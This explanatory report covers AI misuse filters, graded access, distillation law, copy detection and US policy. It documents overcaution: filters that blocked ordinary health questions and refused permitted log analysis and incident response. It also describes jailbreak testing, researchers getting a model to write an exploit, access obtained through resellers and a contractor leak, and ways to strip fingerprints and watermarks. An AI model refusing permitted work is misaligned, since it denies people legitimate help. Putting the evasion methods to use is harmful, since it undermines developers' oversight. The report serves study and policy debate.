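Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but programmers routinely ask about security flaws as part of their work. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list that sorts such requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power station | Block |
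| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Repairing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic calls the low-risk requests that it blocks a "safety margin". With a wide margin, an attacker who fools the filter slightly will usually get something of little use, but the filter also interrupts many honest people. At launch, Fable's filters triggered in just under 5 per cent of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the weapons filters' 0.05 per cent, which is a share of requests, because a session contains many requests. If a filter flags 0.25 per cent of requests independently, about 5 per cent of 20-request sessions will contain at least one flag.

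Fable 5 resisted attack well. An outside partner of Anthropic's found that the model did not comply with any harmful cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreaks. Paid testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), although AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

Within days of the launch, the American government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This prompted the June order. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

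Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that accounts for what other tools can do. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as severe in December 2021. It would now rate zero, because every security scanner detects that flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary health questions, and passed them to a weaker model. In August it retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Most of the early blocks were therefore avoidable, but Anthropic had accepted them to launch weeks or months sooner.

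### Free accounts

The largest chatbots have more than a billion users each, most of whom pay nothing. If a billion people each send one request a day and a filter flags 0.05 per cent, the developer has 500,000 requests to check daily. At one minute each, checking them by hand would take about 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Developers therefore leave most decisions to software and have people review only the worst cases.

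Identity checks are also hard to pay for when users are on a free plan. If a check costs $1, a $20 monthly subscription covers it in less than two days, but checking a billion free users would cost $1 billion. Many of them would leave rather than photograph their passports.

The easier it is to open a new account, the less a ban deters people. A banned free user needs another email address and perhaps another phone number, while a paying customer needs another card. Someone who has shown a passport can't easily get a second one, so a ban can last. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the most dangerous abilities off free accounts, although people with stolen or rented identities can still get access.

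### Resellers

In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API for an identity document. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that this verifies organisations, not individual users. Anyone can use the API through a verified organisation, and proxy resellers depend on this.

A reseller with 500 customers and 100 accounts might send each request through whichever account is free. If one customer is planning an attack, each account carries about 1 per cent of his requests, mixed with those of the other 499 customers, so a reviewer sees 100 accounts with varied and mostly innocent use. If the developer bans one account, the customer loses 1 per cent of his access until the reseller replaces it. The region check covers only the reseller's address, and the customer's name, if anyone recorded it, is in the reseller's files.

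A developer can't ban every account that carries requests from many people, because an honest tutoring app sends thousands of pupils' questions through one account. The developer could require apps to attach a code for each user, which would help honest apps isolate an abuser, but a reseller of access could invent a new code for every request.

### Trusted users

Developers often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is harmful. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, but only the tester has the network owner's permission. With graded access, developers try to solve this problem by letting only vetted users use the chatbot's riskiest abilities.

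Suppose 100,000 people want working exploits, of whom 95,000 are professionals and 5,000 are criminals. A filter that treats them all alike must either refuse the professionals or help the criminals. If vetting admits 80 per cent of the professionals and 2 per cent of the criminals, 76,000 professionals and 100 criminals will get access. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Vetting is attractive because it can exclude most criminals while still serving most professionals, but the criminals who pass will have the strongest tools.

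In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. The programme included about 40 companies, among them Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Defenders need to repair flaws quickly, because in Anthropic's tests Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

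OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, is open to more people and has several levels. The table shows how OpenAI treated three of its models in late November 2026.

| Level | Who may apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals | Normal safeguards | No access |
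| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Only with separate approval |

An individual applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and sign in with a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy. OpenAI also checks a government identity document and screens the applicant much as a bank would, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key should be useless elsewhere. This restriction would have stopped the activist who used Claude for a month through stolen keys.

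A dishonest member can still submit requests for other people. OpenAI forbids members to resell access, but can enforce this only if it detects the resale. The checks can also fail. According to its help pages, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals' Daybreak access and told them to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company expects the vetting, combined with other safeguards, to reduce misuse but not to prevent all of it.

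Developers can also restrict what a model outputs, not just who uses it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background. The customer submits code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask for an exploit. This is safer than letting the customer converse with the model, though an attacker could submit somebody else's public code to find its flaws.

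### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source and documents it had seen. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used details from an earlier leak at another company to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

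At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It later confirmed, in an account of its security work, that the contractors had access for two weeks. The claims about the guesswork and the group's peaceful intentions come from Bloomberg's reporting.

The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. With that many people, a leak is likely even if each one poses little risk. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of misusing or losing it, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but he offered no evidence for that.

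The two weeks are more worrying than the leak. Misuse filters look for harmful requests, so they don't flag people who ask harmless questions through somebody else's access. Only a check on who is connecting would have caught this group. But the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could still end the access once it knew.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He wrote that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models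 to improve safety*.

This decision is easy to confuse with another in the same essay, to delay the start of the next model's training by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), that delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

In January the company's researchers had called their weapons filters ready for everyday use, so the pause may seem surprising. But a filter that is good enough for one model can be too weak for the next. The expected harm is roughly

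number of attempts × share that get through × harm per success

If a new model's help does ten times as much damage per attempt, the filter must let through a tenth as many attempts to keep the total damage the same. A more capable model will probably also attract more attempts. Anthropic also has to filter cyber requests, which are much harder to sort than requests about nerve agents.

The pause is costly to Anthropic, which makes it more credible than a promise. But the company sets the standard, tests its own filters against it and decides when they pass. It has also paused only general release, so it could still give a new model to selected partners.

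### Objections and replies

Privacy suffers most directly, because a business that uses Anthropic's strongest models has to let the company store its conversations for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this period corresponds to a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggests that safety monitoring is becoming more visible to the government. The link is loose, since the order covers models, not customers' conversations. A clearer risk is that thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the conversations, records every time its staff look at them and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases, but customers can't check this.

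Graded access also leaves out whole countries and many small users. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a freelance security tester can't apply for its highest level. When the June order ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations first. The developers' best reply is that repairs reach more people than access does. Everyone who uses Firefox, in any country, benefits from Mozilla's 271 repairs. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Neither measure helps a hospital whose weak point is a program it wrote itself.

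The filters still block some requests from many defenders who have access. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as work Fable should help with, yet Hugging Face found in July that Fable and Opus refused much of it. OpenAI warns that even approved users will get some refusals. Both companies say they are narrowing what they block. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 interrupts harmless work less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more often than Claude Opus 5 does. A security team can't plan around a promise of fewer refusals, which supports Hugging Face's advice to keep a downloaded model ready.

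The hardest objection to answer is that power is concentrated in two companies, which decide, partly in consultation with one government, who may use the best tools for finding software flaws. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", although OpenAI restricts its own cyber models in a similar way.

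Anthropic answers that restricted access is temporary, and it has since widened access. Project Glasswing had grown to about 50 organisations before a further expansion in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Business customers have been able to run Mythos scans on their own code since August. The company also wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. But access to each new model again starts with a small group, so a few organisations may always be several months ahead of everyone else.

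## Licences, terms of use and proof of copying

A developer has no technical control over a downloaded model or a distilled copy, so it has to rely on its legal rights. To enforce those rights, it must prove where the downloaded or distilled model came from.

### Four licences compared

A licence gives people permission to use something on stated conditions. The table compares the MIT licence, Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), Moonshot AI's own licence for Kimi K3, and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. OpenRAIL-M is one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which forbid a list of uses but are otherwise permissive.

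| | MIT | Llama 4 | OpenRAIL-M | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Illegal uses and others on Meta's list | A list that includes giving medical advice | None beyond what the law forbids |
| Commercial limits | None | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | None | Larger companies that host models for others need a separate agreement |
| Attribution | Keep the copyright notice | Display "Built with Llama" | Keep the notices and pass on the list of forbidden uses | Keep the notice; very large products must display "Kimi K3" |
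| Termination | No clause | Meta may end the licence for any breach, and the user must delete the files | No general clause, but the developer reserves a right to restrict forbidden use | No clause |

The Apache licence is another common permissive licence. It differs from the MIT licence mainly by also granting patent rights, which users lose if they file a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent.

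Companies need Meta's permission to use Llama 4 only if they had more than 700 million users when Meta released it. A startup that had ten users at the release in April 2025 would not need permission even if it had 800 million today, so the limit mainly affects companies that were already Meta's rivals. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies people and companies based in the European Union a licence to the models that handle both images and text, although Europeans may use products that others build with those models.

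Kimi K3's licence requires a company that hosts models for others to have an agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. All revenue counts, so a cloud company that earns $25 million a year from renting servers and only $50,000 from Kimi K3 needs an agreement. The licence also requires attribution for products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A games company that earns $5 million a month and uses the model for its characters' dialogue only has to include the copyright notice.

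The blog Interconnected calls the hosting threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required only attribution from large companies. Even that clause was unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean the data for a different model, and how to count users when the licence lets people pass the model on.

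A dispute over attribution arose in March 2026. Cursor, which makes programming software, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A user found Kimi's name in a model identifier the software transmitted. The K2.5 licence had the same attribution thresholds as K3's, and Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, was far above them. Cursor then acknowledged the base model and conceded that it should have named it at launch. Moonshot did not sue, and said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The case shows that publicity can get a base model acknowledged, but no court decided whether the licence was binding.

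Restrictions on harmful use have had even less effect. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in the standard legal analysis, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such a restriction. Stable Diffusion's licences prohibited harassment, yet no developer sued the many people who used the model to make sexual images of others without consent. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that offered such images.

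### Terms against training a competitor

Unlike permissive licences, the terms of hosted services restrict the use of a model to develop competing ones. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid people to use the answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to collect answers automatically. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to train competing AI models. OpenAI has a similar clause for business customers, with a "Permitted Exception" for some kinds of training.

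The word "compete" leaves a lot of room for argument. A hospital that trains a small model on ChatGPT's answers to sort its letters probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but a company that sells the same model to other hospitals might. Some developers have avoided this problem with wider bans. For example, the Microsoft terms that Henderson and Lemley reviewed prohibited using answers to improve any other AI service. Meta once barred people from using Llama 2's answers to improve other language models, but now allows this if the resulting model's name begins with "Llama".

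Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Claude, but Moonshot's own *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) prohibit using the hosted Kimi to develop competing models without permission. Databricks, which also hosts Kimi, forbids its customers to distil it into a competitor. Someone who downloads Kimi K3's weights from Hugging Face accepts no such ban, so whether a person may distil the model can depend on where they get it.

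### Copyright in weights and answers

Nobody has fully tested these bans in court. Most of the analysis concerns American law, which two works cover in detail: Henderson and Lemley's article and *License to Distill* (2026) by Variant, an investment firm that wants small companies to be able to distil leading models. Variant concedes that Anthropic would have strong claims against some copiers.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Main difficulty in a distillation case |
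|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns a protected work, and the defendant copied it | Answers and weights may not be protected |
| Breach of contract | The defendant accepted the terms and broke them, causing loss | The copier may have bought the answers from somebody else |
| Trade secrets | It kept valuable information secret, and the defendant obtained or used it improperly | The copier sees only answers, which the developer sells |
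| Computer misuse | The defendant entered a computer without authorisation, causing at least $5,000 in loss | Courts disagree about which losses count |

Copyright would be the most useful of these, because it binds even people who never accepted any terms. But American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office treats a prompt much like instructions to a commissioned artist and won't register text that a machine produced on its own. Even if a chatbot's answer did qualify, OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in it to the user.

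A developer could argue that the weights are its own work because it chose the training data and the method. Courts protect a program's machine code, which is also a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley reply that machine code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas no person chose the individual weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably a method for turning requests into answers. Scholars have reached similar conclusions about Canadian and EU law. If they are right, Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA rested on a copyright that didn't exist, and a licence for open weights can bind people only as a contract, if at all.

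A copier could also claim fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for new purposes. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court rejected that defence for a startup that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The ruling is of limited help to chatbot developers because human editors had written those summaries and the judge restricted the decision to AI that doesn't generate text.

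### Breach of contract

The terms of use are a better basis for a claim, since customers click to accept them and courts routinely enforce such agreements. But federal copyright law can override a contract that in effect creates a private copyright. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company for collecting and selling posts by X's users. The court threw out the claim because X was using standard terms to control material it didn't own. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position when they assign rights in the answers to the user but forbid one use of them.

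This objection is serious, but it may not defeat a contract claim. Variant cites a review of four decades of rulings in which most courts let contract claims proceed. A paid API also involves a real exchange, unlike a website that anyone can read. Terms on access, such as those against false names and shared accounts, should survive more easily because they concern behaviour and not copying. The difficulty with these terms is proving damages. X's claim over access failed too, because X could show no specific loss from the access itself, and a copier who pays for every request may not have caused any.

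A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a proxy reseller sells transcripts of Claude's answers to a laboratory, Anthropic can sue the reseller, but to hold the laboratory to the same terms, it would have to show that the two acted together. Likewise, somebody who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent had made no promise to Meta.

A ban on competing models could also break antitrust law. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, customers alleged that LinkedIn gave potential competitors access to its API only if they promised not to compete. In 2024 a judge let the case continue without deciding whether such a condition is illegal. A copier would have to show harm to competition as a whole, which is difficult while several companies sell similar models.

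### Trade secrets and hacking

Trade secret law is very well suited to cases of stolen weights. A developer that requires two people to approve any access to the weights has clearly tried to keep them secret, and breaking in is an improper way to get them. The law does not protect the weights of an open-weight model, because they are no longer secret.

A copier who uses distillation never sees the weights, so the developer has to argue that millions of answers together reveal the secrets behind them. According to Variant, no court has accepted this argument. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, has since accused its competitor Doximity of using false doctors' credentials to extract the hidden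 instructions in its chatbot.

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the growing number of trade secret suits partly to how little other protection AI technology has. These suits are still hard to win. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from xAI's former employees. Those employees were at least known by name, whereas a developer that sues over distillation may first have to find out who was behind thousands of accounts.

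Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, depends on whether access was authorised. The Supreme Court has held that people don't break the law by misusing access they legitimately have, so a customer who sells transcripts is probably safe. A copier who opens new accounts under false names after a ban is at much greater risk, because several courts have treated that as access without authorisation. To sue, a developer must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000. If the court counts the cost of an investigation, 25 hours at $200 an hour would be enough. But some courts count only harm to the computers themselves, and ordinary API requests cause none.

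Deception therefore makes a developer's case much stronger. Anthropic has alleged extensive deception, but it presented the February 2026 campaigns as a violation of its terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Gizmodo notes that Anthropic didn't accuse the Chinese companies of anything definitively illegal. One likely reason Anthropic hasn't sued is that an American judgment is very hard to enforce in China.

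### The charge of inconsistency

Many people object to hearing these complaints from companies that trained their own models on other people's books, music and websites. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, and the company settled for $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026, Sony and Warner music publishers sued Anthropic and its chief executive, alleging one of history's "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property" (Axios, *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*, 2026).

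Anthropic replies that distillation is generally legitimate but becomes illicit when a competitor uses networks of fake accounts, breaks the terms of service and undermines export controls. In the authors' lawsuit, the judge accepted that training on books was fair use, and the settlement covered the piracy claims. Anthropic can therefore say that it has never objected to learning from other people's work as such.

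But if how a company obtains material matters, pirated books are a poor starting point. Reddit accuses Anthropic of ignoring its website's terms and getting around its technical barriers, the same kind of conduct Anthropic objects to in its copiers. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, but in March 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument and sent the case back to a state court. The ruling would help Anthropic if it ever sued a distiller for breach of contract, though Anthropic would then have to defend the position it opposed in the Reddit case.

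A better reply is that a distilled chatbot competes directly with the original, while a chatbot rarely replaces the novel it learned from. Courts weigh this difference heavily when they judge fair use. The argument is less convincing for a news site or a programmers' forum, whose readers may well ask a chatbot instead.

### How to recognise a copy

Any of these claims requires proof that one model came from another. A developer without account records has to look for that proof in the models themselves. Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's origin as an open technical problem. They add that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

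| Method | What the investigator needs | Copied weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Detects them well | Detects nothing |
| Planted fingerprint | Permission to send prompts | Detects them if planted beforehand | Rarely detects it |
| Watermarked answers | Prompts, and preferably the weights | Detects nothing | Detects it if the teacher used a watermark |
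| Similar answers | Permission to send prompts | Often detects them | Finds a resemblance, but not its cause |

### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models that companies trained separately have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. An investigator can line up the weights in the same positions and calculate their correlation, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For n unrelated numbers, chance produces a typical correlation of about

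1 / √n

If two models are unrelated, the correlation between their weights typically differs from zero by only about 0.0003 when 10 million weights are compared. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still has a correlation close to 1 with the original, which chance can't explain.

A careful thief can hide the correlation between a copied model's weights and the original's by shuffling the units inside each layer, along with their connections. The units have no natural order, so shuffling them doesn't change any of the model's answers, but it reduces the correlation to nearly zero. Investigators therefore have to match the units by what they do before comparing the weights.

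Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They shuffle one model's units many times and count how often a shuffled version resembles the other model as closely as the original does. If none of 999 shuffled versions does, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including heavily fine-tuned ones. A second version, designed to catch thieves who disguise the weights, also worked in their experiments, but it doesn't set an exact limit on false alarms.

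Cruder comparisons can start disputes that nobody can settle. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it. The group had compared how widely the weights spread in each layer rather than the individual weights, which gave it only a few dozen numbers per kind of weight. Those numbers tend to rise and fall smoothly from the first layer to the last, so two unrelated models with similar designs might also correlate strongly. The correlation was a good reason to investigate further, but it did not prove copying.

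### Planted fingerprints

A developer that suspects a competitor of copying its model often cannot inspect the competitor's weights. It can prepare for this before release by fine-tuning its model to answer a secret, meaningless string of characters with an unlikely word. If a competitor's product later gives the same answer to that string, it probably contains the developer's model.

Testing several secret prompts makes false alarms rare. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the expected answer to any one prompt, its chance of getting five out of five right is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

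Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted secret fingerprint prompts in 11 models and found that they survived fine-tuning without affecting ordinary answers. A copier who learns one of these prompts can block it, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 of them into a single Llama model with 8 billion weights. These also survived ordinary fine-tuning.

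A fingerprint is much less certain to survive when the copier tries to remove it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful. Blocking strange prompts or rewriting unlikely answers can be enough. Fingerprints also rarely pass to a model distilled from the original, since the copier would have to send the secret prompt to the original by accident.

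### Watermarks that a student inherits

To trace distillation, a developer can mark the answers instead of the model. In the usual method, a secret key divides all tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division at each step, and the teacher model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on many such answers picks up some of the preference.

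In ordinary text about half the tokens are green. If an investigator finds G green tokens among N that the student wrote, the strength of the evidence is

z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

Suppose 5,200 out of 10,000 tokens are green. Then z = 200 / 50 = 4, which a model that had not copied would produce about once in 30,000 tests. So even an excess of two percentage points is convincing if the sample is long enough.

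Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed on real models that training a student model on another model's watermarked text leaves a detectable trace. When they had the student's weights, they detected the training with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, even if only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. Detection is harder through an API, and the trace fades as the student trains on other text.

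A copier can also remove the trace on purpose. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) found that the inherited watermark could be eliminated by having another model paraphrase the collected answers, or by correcting the student model's preferences after training. The second method took little computation and kept what the student had learned. Moonshot's terms describe marking Kimi's output with visible labels and data hidden in files. These marks would not hinder a copier who collects only the text, because neither is copied with it.

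### Similar answers

If a model has no planted mark, an investigator can ask it and the suspected copy the same questions and see how often they agree. Agreement proves little on its own, because every competent model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The investigator also has to measure how often unrelated models agree on the same prompts.

Suppose unrelated models choose the same next token for half of 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the original on 600. If the prompts are independent, chance would usually produce between about 470 and 530 matches, so the two models probably have something in common. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) applied this idea to more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They found 80 to 90 per cent of the models derived from a given original, and 5 to 10 per cent of their accusations were wrong. That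 error rate is low enough for choosing whom to investigate but too high for a lawsuit. The study also covered only models with at most 4 billion weights, many of which had gone through only ordinary fine-tuning.

The test is weaker still as evidence of distillation, because two models can resemble each other if both learned from a third, or from the same web pages. Rare abilities and shared mistakes are stronger evidence. In 2024 a team with links to Stanford published Llama3-V, a model that could read images. The Chinese developers of an earlier open-weight model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, noticed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips and made the same errors as their own model. They had taught their model to read the characters from unpublished scans. The team withdrew Llama3-V, and two of its members apologised.

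### When a model gives the wrong name

People often suspect copying when a chatbot identifies itself as a competitor's product. In December 2024, the researcher Lucas Beyer asked DeepSeek's V3 eight times which model it was, and it answered ChatGPT five times. A language model's answers about its origin depend only on its training and its instructions. The web contains many conversations in which the answer to "Who are you?" is "ChatGPT", so a model can learn this reply even if nobody distilled ChatGPT. The answers from OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's web data would be enough to explain V3's replies.

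Chatbots often misidentify themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven were confused about their identity. It compared their answers and attributed the confusion to error rather than copying. If 20 of 100 new models were secret copies of ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of the copies and 25 per cent of the others called themselves ChatGPT, 8 copies and 20 other models would use the name. A model that used it would therefore still be more likely not to be a copy. A model's use of its correct name is even weaker evidence that it was not copied, because a developer can teach a copy to use a new name with a small amount of fine-tuning.

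## What governments have done about open models and unauthorised copies

A developer that is unlikely to win a lawsuit against a copier in China can ask its own government to act. Governments can also set conditions for publishing model weights. Most of the measures they had taken or proposed by early December 2026 are American, and few of those are law.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 | What it cannot reach |
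|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, a White House memorandum | Federal agencies | In effect since April, without penalties | Copiers, unless an agency uses some other power |
| H.R. 8283, on theft of AI models | Agencies and, through sanctions, foreign copiers | Through committee; no vote by the full House | Copying of open-weight models |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Only the standards agency NIST | Proposed in October | Developers that ignore voluntary guidance |
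| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced in October | Private buyers |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Not passed | Private buyers and other agencies |
| House chairs' report on Chinese models | Nobody | Published in November | Everything, unless Congress acts on it |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | In force | Most people who alter a downloaded copy |
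| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies that serve the public in mainland China | In force | Use of Chinese weights abroad |

### The White House memorandum

The US government placed few restrictions on open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most powerful models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

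On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent all agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation", according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. Under the memorandum, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government will tell American companies what it knows about copiers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

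That last promise doesn't commit the government to any specific action. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends specific accountability mechanisms and a policy that connects distillation with access to advanced chips.

The promise to help companies coordinate addresses a legal obstacle, because competitors that exchange information may break antitrust law. In April, uncertainty about this was still limiting what American developers told each other about distillation. If Anthropic could send OpenAI a banned reseller's payment details within the hour, OpenAI could close the same reseller's accounts before the copier switched to them. Just Security recommends an official statement that such exchanges are legal, like the one American regulators issued for cybersecurity in 2014.

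A day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls.

### The bill on theft of AI models

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, carries tougher consequences. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and a week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists no vote by the full House. Congress could still attach H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill, which was also unfinished in early December.

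The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced by Huizenga and Moolenaar, defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model without authorisation to train or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of requests, for instance if their timing matches the development of a new model.

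The State Department would have 180 days to identify who carried out such attacks, and would publish the names for up to five years. A committee of several agencies would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. The president could also freeze a copier's property in the United States.

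These penalties are limited. Freezing property is optional, and in the bill as introduced, the compulsory vote covers only attacks after the 180-day assessment is complete. Officials would therefore not have to vote on Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges with Claude, though they could add Alibaba to the list under existing powers. Just Security argues that this discretion is useful because the government can offer to withhold penalties if a company stops. That works only if the company believes the threat, and Just Security concedes that earlier American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property were disappointing.

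何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports experts' objections to a US bill against AI model theft. They say its definition is too broad and relies on terms of service that companies can change at will, and that the government could name someone as a copier based only on a company's claim. They want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

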